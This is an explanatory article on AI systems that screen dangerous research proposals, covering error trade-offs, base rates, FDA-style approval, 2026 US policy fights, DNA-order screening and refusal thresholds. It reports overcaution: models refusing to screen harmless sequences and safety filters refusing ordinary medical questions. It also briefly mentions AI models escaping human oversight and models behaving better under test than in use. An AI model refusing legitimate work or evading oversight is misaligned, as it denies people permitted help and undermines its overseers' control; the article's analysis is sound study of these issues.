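# Designing an AI system to screen dangerous research: overcaution, delay and capture

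## What a research gatekeeper does and the two ways it can be wrong

A research gatekeeper is a person or body whose approval scientists need before they start a project. Universities, funders and governments all act as gatekeepers, mostly through committees, and AI systems are beginning to do some of the reading.

Suppose a laboratory proposes to alter a bird flu virus so that it spreads more easily between mammals. The scientists want to learn which mutations to watch for in wild birds, so that health agencies can prepare vaccines early. The same experiment would create a virus that could start an epidemic if it leaked, and the published results would help a hostile reader make one. This is gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties and is the subject of a new US policy in 2026. It is one kind of dual-use research, whose results can be used for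 good or harm. A research gatekeeper has to approve, reject or delay the experiment before anyone knows how it will turn out.

The applicant is the person, institution or AI system proposing to do the research. The operator is the body that runs the gate and sets its rules and definitions. The screener, if there is one, is an AI system that reads the proposals and recommends approval, refusal or closer review.

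### Two errors, and the cost of waiting

The flu project either should go ahead or is too dangerous to allow, and the gatekeeper either approves or refuses it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The project is too dangerous | The project should go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Gatekeeper approves** | False approval: the harm can now happen | Correct approval: the benefit can arrive |
| **Gatekeeper refuses** | Correct refusal: the harm does not happen | False rejection: the benefit is lost |

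The flu experiment might be acceptable in a high-containment laboratory and reckless in an ordinary one, so a good gatekeeper often asks for changes before deciding whether to approve a project.

"False positive" refers to opposite errors in drug regulation and in studies of AI filters. Drug regulators test whether a drug works and is safe enough, so a positive result means the drug is good, and a false positive (a Type I error) is a bad drug that they approved. Engineers who build danger detectors, such as AI filters, test for danger, so a positive result is an alarm, and a false positive is a harmless case that set it off and is likely to be wrongly rejected.

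Delaying a sound project is like a temporary false rejection, because the benefit comes late and some of the people it would have helped have died by then. Delaying a dangerous project can be useful if the laboratory spends the time improving its containment. Overcaution means refusing or delaying more than the harm from the two errors justifies. A gatekeeper that turns away many harmless projects is not necessarily overcautious, because if one false approval could start a pandemic, a fair number of false rejections may be worth accepting.

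A screener can usually do no better than estimate the probability that a project is dangerous, say 3%. It rejects the project if the estimate is above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold reduces false approvals but increases false rejections, so the right setting depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other.

How many of the flagged projects are harmless also depends on the base rate, the share of submitted projects that are dangerous. If the base rate is 0.5%, 5 of every 1,000 projects are dangerous. A screener that caught all five and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would also stop about 20 harmless projects, four for every dangerous one.

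These errors can all be honest mistakes, whereas capture consistently shifts a gatekeeper's decisions away from the public interest and toward a particular group's interest. A captured gatekeeper still makes false approvals and false rejections, but they follow a pattern because it is lenient with the favoured group's risky projects and obstructs sound projects from the group's rivals. Capture is rarely visible in a single decision, and most of the evidence on how it happens comes from drug regulation.

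Software already does some gatekeeping. Companies that make DNA to order compare ordered sequences with those of known pathogens, and AI developers filter requests on dangerous subjects. When Anthropic reopened public access to its Claude Fable model in 2026, it added guardrails that more often pass a request to a weaker model (Londoño, 2026, *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*). *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) raises the possibility that much of AI regulation will consist of laboratories and models monitoring one another. The tools now in use mostly judge a single order or question, which is easier than judging a whole research plan.

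### How the FDA decides on a drug

The most studied gatekeeper is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe its method as approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take a further step, such as selling a product. The FDA can dictate how firms run a trial because a firm that ignores its standards will not get the drug to market. By contrast, a 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results but did not make any approval depend on them.

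A firm first tests a new drug on animals. Before testing it on people, the firm needs the FDA to accept the molecule as an investigational new drug. The firm then tests for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers in Phase I trials, and for safety and effectiveness in patients in Phases II and III. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the firm does. The firm then submits an enormous dossier, the new drug application, which the agency approves or refuses. After approval, the agency can order more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the expense comes from the experiments before the decision.

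Congress gave the FDA its power to screen drugs in two steps, as a former FDA employee recounts in the magazine Asterisk. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress gave the agency authority to check that drugs were safe before sale. In 1962 it added authority over effectiveness and clinical research, after the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had declined to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused devastating birth defects in other countries. The public could see that this refusal was correct because other countries had approved the drug, whereas normally nobody finds out what a refused product would have done.

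The *Asterisk* review of Carpenter's history of the FDA also describes a less visible influence. By defining "safety" and "efficacy", the agency shaped which drugs firms developed and how. In 1982 the biotechnology company Genentech did not ask whether the FDA would accept the outcomes it had chosen to measure in a trial, and was surprised by the rejection. An operator that defines "dangerous research" would probably gain similar influence over what scientists choose to propose.

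### When approval regulation suits a technology

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug regulation developed under favourable conditions. The regulator oversees a specific, identifiable molecule. It knows who is developing molecules, partly because firms must identify themselves to claim patents. It also knows most of what can go wrong. Harms such as liver damage have their own measurements and statistics, and trials are large enough to measure how often harms occur. Firms would struggle to hide a trial, or to sell a drug secretly when doctors and insurers stand between them and the patient. There are also few enough firms for the regulator to monitor.

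Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, fits this list poorly. A customer can retrain a model, or embed it in software that gives it new abilities, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval. The tests are also weaker. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, tend to look for failures that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better under test than in use. AI developers face far less scrutiny than banks, for which US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

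Some of the conditions look more hopeful. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a regulator could detect it through the data centres, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. Carpenter and Ezell say they are not claiming that a good fit is impossible, and that policy or changes in the industry could improve it.

Judged against the same list, research proposals do fairly well on identifying the applicant and the project, at least when the work needs a grant or a special laboratory. Research that needs only a computer is much easier to hide. The serious difficulty is testing. The FDA has years of data by the time it makes its final decision, but a research gatekeeper has to judge a plan, because the experiment that would show how dangerous the altered flu virus is would be the one the applicant wants permission to run. The closest FDA equivalent is the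 earlier permission to begin human trials, where a small number of consenting volunteers carry the risk.

### Where the drug comparison is weak

A bad drug harms the people who take it, but an escaped pathogen can harm people who had no connection with the research. The FDA can also withdraw a drug, whereas nobody can recall an escaped pathogen or a published method for making one. Carpenter argues that FDA-style rules, applied unchanged, would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the risks are potentially transmissible. That reason is at least as strong for virology.

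A gatekeeper for dangerous research lacks the second chance that a drug regulator has. The FDA can approve a drug on incomplete evidence partly because it can keep learning afterwards. Even for drugs, this works less well than it should. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. If a virus escaped from approved research, follow-up could not undo the harm.

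The timing of the review matters too. There is little risk that anyone will seize a drug that failed in development and use it for another purpose. But a dangerous virus is a hazard even in the freezer, and thieves can copy an AI model from its developer's servers before any release. Review at the point of sale or publication comes too late for either, which is why Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs, as well as releases, should need a regulator's approval.

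The FDA's record is still useful. Most proposals that reach a screener could not start an epidemic, and the operator can often halt an ordinary project halfway. The people who decide probably face pressures similar to those at the FDA. The record seems a good guide to how gatekeepers behave, though a poor one to how much harm a single false approval could do.

### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

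The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the comparison with FDA drug approval to Congress in 2023. In 2026 it became a political fight in the United States, over the release of AI models rather than over research proposals. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which models that might create security vulnerabilities would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

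Opponents pointed to the FDA's own record. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, writing in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), noted that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number in testing had risen from around 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000. This is weak evidence of false rejection, because the figures do not show how many of the extra drugs worked or how many their makers abandoned.

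*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, makes a better case. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so even a short review would use up much of a model's useful life. Most of the drug's years go on research and trials, though the FDA's demands account for part of them. The piece also argues that large companies can afford the lawyers while startups and university laboratories cannot, and that vetting a tool that produces speech may breach the First Amendment. Its main example of deadly delay is beta blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after European ones. That was half a century ago, and according to the *Asterisk* piece, the lag has since gone and the FDA has lately been the fastest drug reviewer in the world. Slow review seems to result more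 from staffing and rules than from gatekeeping itself.

The opponents have prevailed so far. President Trump put off signing an executive order planned for May 21, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI czar David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on June 2 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

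The voluntary scheme became partly compulsory. By Londoño's account, after Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down, and Fable stayed offline for weeks. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes an FDA for AI but argues that such informal control may be worse. A formal regulator has to follow an established process, publish its reasons and allow appeals. In this case, outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. A government without a formal gatekeeper for research can likewise stop a project, with fewer rules about how it does so.

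Meanwhile, support for a binding gate grew. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-September Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Two days after that report, a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI, 2026) urged senators to have government rather than companies set binding standards, to require independent audits and to let states go further. It cited that summer's incidents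 of AI models escaping human oversight.

In October Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, said on a podcast that drug companies do something like a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported the remarks in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*. But drug companies spend that money on trials that measure known harms in comparable patients, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI has tests of that quality yet. Until it does, a regulator could require the same spending and still be unable to tell a false approval from a correct one.

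## How an AI screener reads a proposal and how often it errs

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes software close to an AI screener for dangerous research. It looked for dual-use research among preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review. These papers were already public, so the software had nothing to approve or refuse, but it followed the steps that a screener for proposals would need. It took in the text, applied a written definition of danger, scored the text against a rubric, repeated the scoring and sorted the results. Each step can miss a dangerous project or flag a harmless one, and later steps often cannot correct the error.

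### Intake

Sharma and colleagues started with 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025 on the biology server bioRxiv. A keyword filter searched the titles and abstracts for laboratory techniques, policy terms, and the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It kept 2,361 papers (4.5%), and the researchers gave the 1,000 most recent to a language model, GPT-4.1.

Titles and abstracts leave out much of what a reviewer would want to know, often including how well the laboratory can contain a pathogen. A proposal screener would read the whole plan, but it would still depend on what the applicant chose to include.

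The keyword filter can also permanently miss a paper that deserves a flag, because the papers it drops get no further review. To check for this, the researchers scored 500 random preprints that the filter had dropped. The average score was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5, which is reassuring about the typical dropped paper, but 500 is a small sample for finding rare exceptions. Even if none of the 500 deserved a flag, up to about 0.6% of all dropped papers could still deserve one (the usual 95% limit), or some 300 papers.

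### The written definition of danger

The keywords and most of the scoring criteria came from the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research and from the control list of the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Nine criteria covered types of experiment, such as making a pathogen more lethal or a vaccine less effective. Three covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The researchers wrote the other five to pick out technical detail that might help someone misuse the work, and had not yet checked them against any official standard.

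Two months after the preprint appeared, the White House replaced the 2024 policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the new policy covers plans to create or modify an agent that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, including an agent designed on a computer, but mostly doesn't cover purely computational research. An operator would have to rewrite the screener's instructions to match, and some projects would then be classified differently even though neither the projects nor the AI had changed. If the policy's definition is bad, a screener that applies it correctly can still approve research that should be stopped.

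People who screen DNA orders have a similar problem. Many of their rules rely on lists of named organisms. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, argued that within 18 months the definition of a dangerous sequence should go beyond such lists and reflect the hazard of the sequence itself. Two people will nearly always agree on whether an organism is on a list. But a list causes false alarms, because dangerous organisms have many harmless genes, and it misses hazards from unlisted organisms. A definition based on hazard would be closer to what the operator cares about, but probably harder to apply consistently.

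### Scoring against a rubric

GPT-4.1 gave each paper a score from 0 to 5 on each of the 17 criteria. A 0 meant no evidence of the concern, a 3 meant clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence, and a 5 meant explicit evidence. Contextual evidence is a clue in the experiment's design, such as the choice of animal, that points to a concern the abstract does not state outright.

These scores measure how clearly a text shows a topic, not how dangerous the research is. The researchers' instructions to the model included a worked example, a hamster study that compared how several strains of H5N1 bird flu spread. The sample answer gave it 5 for involving a possible pandemic pathogen and 3 for enhancing one, although the title describes a comparison of strains and health agencies would want to know the result. An operator could not treat such a score as a probability of danger and compare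 it with a threshold until someone had found out how often projects with that score are dangerous.

The wording of the instructions can also shift the threshold unintentionally. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell scientifically strong research proposals from weak ones, as judged by experts. Under ordinary instructions, the open model Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4% of the weak proposals and passed every strong one. Under harsher instructions, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but passed only 74.4% of the strong ones. A danger screener might respond differently, since the benchmark tests soundness, but an operator should probably still treat every prompt edit as a policy change and retest the screener.

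Some models refuse to screen some of the material they are given, even when it is harmless. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 stand-ins and 18 harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either.

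The operator has to decide how to treat such a refusal. Treating it as a verdict of danger would have stopped 37% of the harmless sequences given to Sonnet 5 without examining them, while treating it as a pass would have let through more than half of the toxin stand-ins. Sending refused sequences to a person is safer, but that person would have had to review 94 of the 200. The refusals also distort any accuracy figure for these models, because the figure covers only the sequences they screened.

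### Repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Sharma and colleagues therefore had the model score every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and averaged the scores. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when the runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Under a common rule, alpha should be at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones.

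GPT-4.1's consistency scores on the 17 criteria ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, and nine fell below even the tentative standard. The model was fairly consistent about whether a paper involved a potential pandemic pathogen (0.78) and least consistent about whether a paper revealed how to make or obtain a dangerous agent (0.33). The researchers partly blamed their own loose definitions for this.

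Averaging several runs reduces random error. If the errors in three runs are independent, the typical error of their average is 1/√3, or about 58%, of the typical error in a single run. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time, so all three runs can give the same wrong answer.

Changing the model can alter scores more than running the same model again. When the researchers gave the screened papers to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the average score was 0.19, against 1.16 from GPT-4.1. A cut-off of 3 has a quite different effect with each of these models, so an operator who upgraded a screener's model would have to reset the threshold. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also reports strong disagreement among three AI models that scored the same harmful research proposals.

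### Sorting, and why most flags are wrong

Sharma and colleagues flagged a paper if its average score reached 3 on any criterion. This rule flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers: 142 for pandemic pathogens, 114 for dangerous types of experiment and 53 for technical detail. Some papers met more than one criterion, but only 13 met all three.

A rule that flags a paper for a single high score lets false alarms add up across criteria. If each of the 17 criteria had an independent 1% chance of wrongly reaching 3, the rule would flag 16% of harmless papers. Real criteria overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but adding a criterion can only increase the number of flags.

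Nobody knows how many of the 232 papers were dangerous, because experts did not check the flags on any large scale. The researchers say they are not calling the papers dangerous or their authors negligent. Their method also raised flags on a later paper about how a bat coronavirus might spill over into people, although that work had an obvious public health purpose. The 23% is a guide to how much work the screener would create for reviewers, not an error rate.

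A working screener would approve some proposals, refuse others and send the rest to human review. Sharma and colleagues make a milder suggestion, that biosafety committees at research institutions use the screener's scores to decide which proposals their experts read first. Either way, the reviewers' workload depends heavily on the base rate of dangerous proposals.

Suppose applicants submit 100,000 proposals, 100 of them dangerous, and the screener catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

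| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,090 flags, 95 are right, which is under 2%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of dangerous projects that the screener catches and *w* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*).

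With a base rate as low as 0.1%, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on *w*, the share of harmless proposals the screener wrongly flags. Raising *c*, the share of dangerous proposals it catches, from 95% to 100% would add five correct flags per 100,000 proposals. For half the flags to be correct, the screener could wrongly flag only about one harmless proposal in 1,050, but it flags one in 20.

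If the operator refused everything the screener flagged, it would make about 53 false rejections for each dangerous project it stopped. If it sent the flags to reviewers who spent two hours on each, they would need more than 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. That may be worthwhile, since without the screener they would have to read all 100,000 proposals. But no reviewer would see the 94,910 proposals that weren't flagged, including five dangerous ones. If *c* were 80% rather than the estimated 95%, the screener would miss 20 dangerous proposals.

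### Keyword rules against a language model

The figures of 95% and 5% are assumptions, and real screeners may do much worse. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated methods on 959 real applications to a national funding programme in India. The methods screened for relevance rather than danger, judging which proposals fitted a call that favoured policy research over technology development. A committee had already selected 323 proposals for peer review and rejected the other 636, and the researchers treated its decisions as correct.

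| | Keyword rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly rejected, of the 323 the committee selected** | 68 (21%) | 175 (54%) |
| **Wrongly passed, of the 636 the committee rejected** | 115 (18%) | 96 (15%) |

The language model missed far more of the proposals that the committee wanted experts to see. It would have rejected over half of them, though it would also have wrongly passed 19 fewer proposals. Nagarajappa and colleagues consider this a bad trade-off for a funder. Peer reviewers can still turn down a weak proposal that gets through, but they can't recover a good one that the software has rejected. Screening for dangerous research requires weighing the errors differently, because a wrongly passed proposal might lead to an epidemic.

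The two methods differed in more than how they read proposals. People who knew the call for proposals wrote the keyword lists specifically for it. The language model worked alongside fixed rules that rejected any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, and those rules may account for some of its false rejections. The researchers also say they did not set out to rank particular models, and a better model or prompt might have outperformed the keyword lists.

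The funder would not have found the problem from overall accuracy, which was 72% for the language model and 81% for the keyword rules. It became obvious only when the researchers separated the two kinds of error. Another advantage of keyword rules is that an official can trace a rejection to a particular word and correct the list. A language model can give a reason for its answer, but nobody can be sure that the reason produced the answer.

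### Judging AI safety proposals

Relevance is fairly simple to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on a harder task, picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research (research on how to prevent harm from AI systems).

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals based on the questions behind real proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had been strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. Scores from other researchers, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion, favored the same proposal 77% of the time.

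The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at maximum effort and 48% at low effort, where guessing would give 50%. None of the other models did measurably better than chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. An operator can cancel out much of this effect by asking in both orders, as Baig and colleagues did, but not when the screener reads one proposal at a time.

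Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that the test's designers chose because somebody had a clear and confident preference. On ordinary proposals, a screener may therefore often have no expert consensus to match, and an operator that trained it on one reviewer's opinions might be teaching it that reviewer's taste.

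A reader commenting on the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, and Fable used little text for its reasoning and could not search the web. The timetable supports the point about the researchers, who had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. People and models might both do better with more time, but an operator with thousands of proposals may not be able to spend more than ten minutes on each.

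Baig and colleagues also tested several models released after Fable 5, including Claude Opus 5, and all of them scored lower than Fable 5. With 92 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about ten points either way, so these results don't show that models are getting worse. Danger may be easier to recognise than quality, because the name of a pathogen is a clearer clue than the promise of an idea, but *TASTE* did not test this.

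### Safety classifiers in front of chat models

Millions of people already deal with automated screeners when they ask a chatbot about biology. AI companies use two layers of protection. The model itself may refuse, and separate programs called classifiers check for dangerous content. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes both layers for an OpenAI model.

These classifiers also have to find rare dangerous requests among many harmless ones. Anthropic's production system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), does this in two stages. A check that takes little compute screens all traffic, and a more careful set of classifiers examines the requests it flags. The company measured how often the system refused real users' requests in the first week after release and judged the rate acceptable. Because almost all users are harmless, this rate is a reasonable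 estimate of how often the system rejects harmless requests, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through.

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average can hide a much higher rate among the few users who work on sensitive subjects. For example, if 10% of sessions concerned biology and the biology filter triggered in 4% of all sessions, it could be interrupting 40% of the biology sessions.

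Tests on medical questions suggest that something like this happens. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused ordinary medical questions at rates well above Anthropic's average. Some came from medical board examinations and covered anatomy, physiology and pharmacology. Others asked for a diagnosis of an inherited metabolic disease from a routine list of symptoms. Anthropic says the biology and chemistry filter is for content that could help someone do harm, such as the design of a pathogen. The testers could not tell from outside whether the filter blocks much more than that or whether something Anthropic has not described is causing the refusals.

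These were examination questions for doctors. Biologists who work with pathogens use language much closer to what the filter is designed to detect, and probably get more refusals, though a survey of working biologists would be better evidence than these questions.

A classifier can block many more harmless requests when they look dangerous. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured the gap between the share of harmful requests that a classifier blocked and the share of harmless ones. With ordinary harmless requests, the gap was 87 percentage points for one text classifier and 80 for another. With harmless requests that looked dangerous, the gaps fell to 22 and 71 points, respectively. The harmful requests were the same in both comparisons, so the first classifier must have blocked at least 65% of the harmless requests that looked dangerous.

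In an office that reviews pathogen research, nearly every sound proposal resembles a dangerous one, because vaccine developers and people planning an attack may name the same virus and some of the same techniques. A classifier's record on ordinary chat is therefore likely to overstate its accuracy on such proposals, so an operator should test it on legitimate work from the field it will judge. The two classifiers would have seemed about equally good in tests that used only everyday requests.

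Some users get past AI companies' safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2026 that these users included working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that sell custom-made DNA have been screening for much longer. In 2002 scientists showed they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that DNA companies could choose to use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

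An ordered sequence is what the customer will actually receive, whereas a proposal is a description by someone who wants approval. But the sequence does not show how the customer intends to use it, so companies also check who the customer is.

On November 5, 2026, the White House made screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders a condition of federal life sciences funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

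The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from some limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027.

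The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that, before this policy, the government relied mainly on suppliers' own word that they were screening properly. Now NIST will set the standards and test the screeners, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. NIST will also test both screeners and suppliers by trying to trick them. Outside testing is probably the most useful part of the policy for anyone designing a screener for research proposals, because it measures errors instead of relying on the operator's assurance.

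Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder, but he found some of its key wording vague and warned that it would greatly increase the work of institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but leaves many older ones in use, and that screening is only one of many defences a country needs.

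The policy also leaves out anyone without federal funding. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening further.

DNA screeners have a common test, but screeners of research proposals don't. EBRC says that NIST's test set for DNA screening works well and that industry broadly accepts its definitions of passing and failing. The best-known target for DNA screening comes from *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, which Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests by 2030.

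That target counts providers who succeed, so it does not directly give the share of dangerous orders caught. It also has no counterpart for false alarms, and Monrad and colleagues say only that ordering should remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers. They also want policies to keep attackers from learning which providers are weak. This is sensible, but it means outsiders may never see error rates for individual companies.

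### Accuracy on real dangerous proposals

No study has measured how well an AI screener detects real dangerous proposals when they are about as rare as they are in practice. Such a study would have to be large. Suppose a screener catches about 95% of dangerous proposals and the operator wants to measure that rate to within five percentage points. By the standard formula for a 95% margin of error, the test needs about 73 dangerous proposals (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.05²). If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, experts would have to read and classify about 73,000 to find that many.

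The experts' labels would also be uncertain. Experts would disagree about some proposals, and if a gatekeeper had refused a project, it would have no outcome to show who was right.

Researchers could write dangerous proposals for a test, which would be much cheaper, though they would have to keep the results secret. The invented examples may also be too obvious. A real proposal such as the bird flu experiment would probably come from a respected laboratory with a good public health reason for the work, and the danger might depend on one step in the methods. A screener could miss a proposal like that even if it caught every invented one.

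## Where to set the line between approval and refusal

Suppose a screener estimates a 1% chance that a project is dangerous. A standard formula from decision theory sets a threshold for refusal based on how harmful it would be to approve a dangerous project or refuse a safe one. The operator should refuse the project if 1% is above that threshold.

Let *p* be the probability that the project is dangerous. Let *B* be the net loss from refusing a harmless project and *H* the net loss from approving a dangerous one. Approving has an expected loss of *pH*, because the harm comes only if the project is dangerous. Refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. The operator should refuse when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

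*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If refusing a harmless project costs 20 lives on average and approving a dangerous one costs 19,980, the threshold for refusal is 20/20,000, or a 0.1% chance of danger. The project with a 1% chance is well above that. If *H* were a tenth as large, the threshold would rise to about 1% and the same project would be a borderline case. Doubling both losses would leave the threshold unchanged, since it depends only on their ratio.

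Both losses count only the difference from what would have happened anyway. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) argue in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that refusing an experiment like the bird flu project frees money and staff for other work on flu, so the loss is only the extra benefit the risky experiment would have brought. If a safer experiment could save 18 of the 20 lives, *B* is 2 and the threshold falls to 0.01%.

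The formula can justify refusing projects that are almost certainly harmless. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 proposals were dangerous and the screener flagged 5,090. With *B* at 20 and *H* at 19,980, approving everything would result in the loss of about 2 million lives, and so would refusing everything. Refusing only the flagged proposals would reduce the loss to about 200,000, half from the five dangerous projects that were approved and half from the 4,995 harmless ones that were refused. A flagged proposal has less than a 2% chance of being dangerous, but that is still nearly 19 times the threshold for refusal.

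### When to ask for changes or more information

The operator can also send a proposal to experts or ask the applicant for details. Such a review can at most remove the expected loss from deciding now, which is the smaller of *pH* and (1 − *p*)*B*. With the same losses, that maximum is about 20 lives for a proposal exactly on the 0.1% line and about one life for a typical unflagged proposal, which has a 0.005% chance of danger. The operator has to weigh this benefit against the reviewers' time and any lives lost while a sound project waits.

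Real reviewers make mistakes, and a review is useless if no result could change the decision. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly condemn 10% of harmless ones. For a proposal on the line, they would cut the expected loss from about 20 lives to 4. But their approval would not justify overturning a flag, because a flagged proposal they cleared would still have about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, twice the threshold. To justify it, they would need to catch more than 95% of dangerous projects, and that assumes they don't tend to make the same mistakes as the screener. An operator that sends every flag to human review should therefore find out how good the reviewers are. If they are mediocre and *H* is this large, the review takes time without giving anyone a good reason to approve the project.

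Asking for changes can be better than either approval or refusal. For the project with a 1% chance of danger, approval has an expected loss of about 200 lives and refusal about 20. If moving the work to a more secure laboratory cut the chance of danger to 0.05%, and the delay led to three deaths, the expected loss would be about 13 lives, so the operator should ask for the move. *A Plea for Caution* recommended something similar for the flu viruses that researchers had adapted to spread between ferrets. Its minimum conditions were that only a few laboratories with the highest level of security do the work, and that each project show considerable potential to help ward off a pandemic.

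### The same rule in drug trials

Drug regulators face a version of this problem with much better data. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used Bayesian decision analysis, which weights the harm from each error by its probability and picks the rule with the lowest expected harm. They applied it to the false-approval rate, the chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. The usual limit is 2.5%, whatever the disease.

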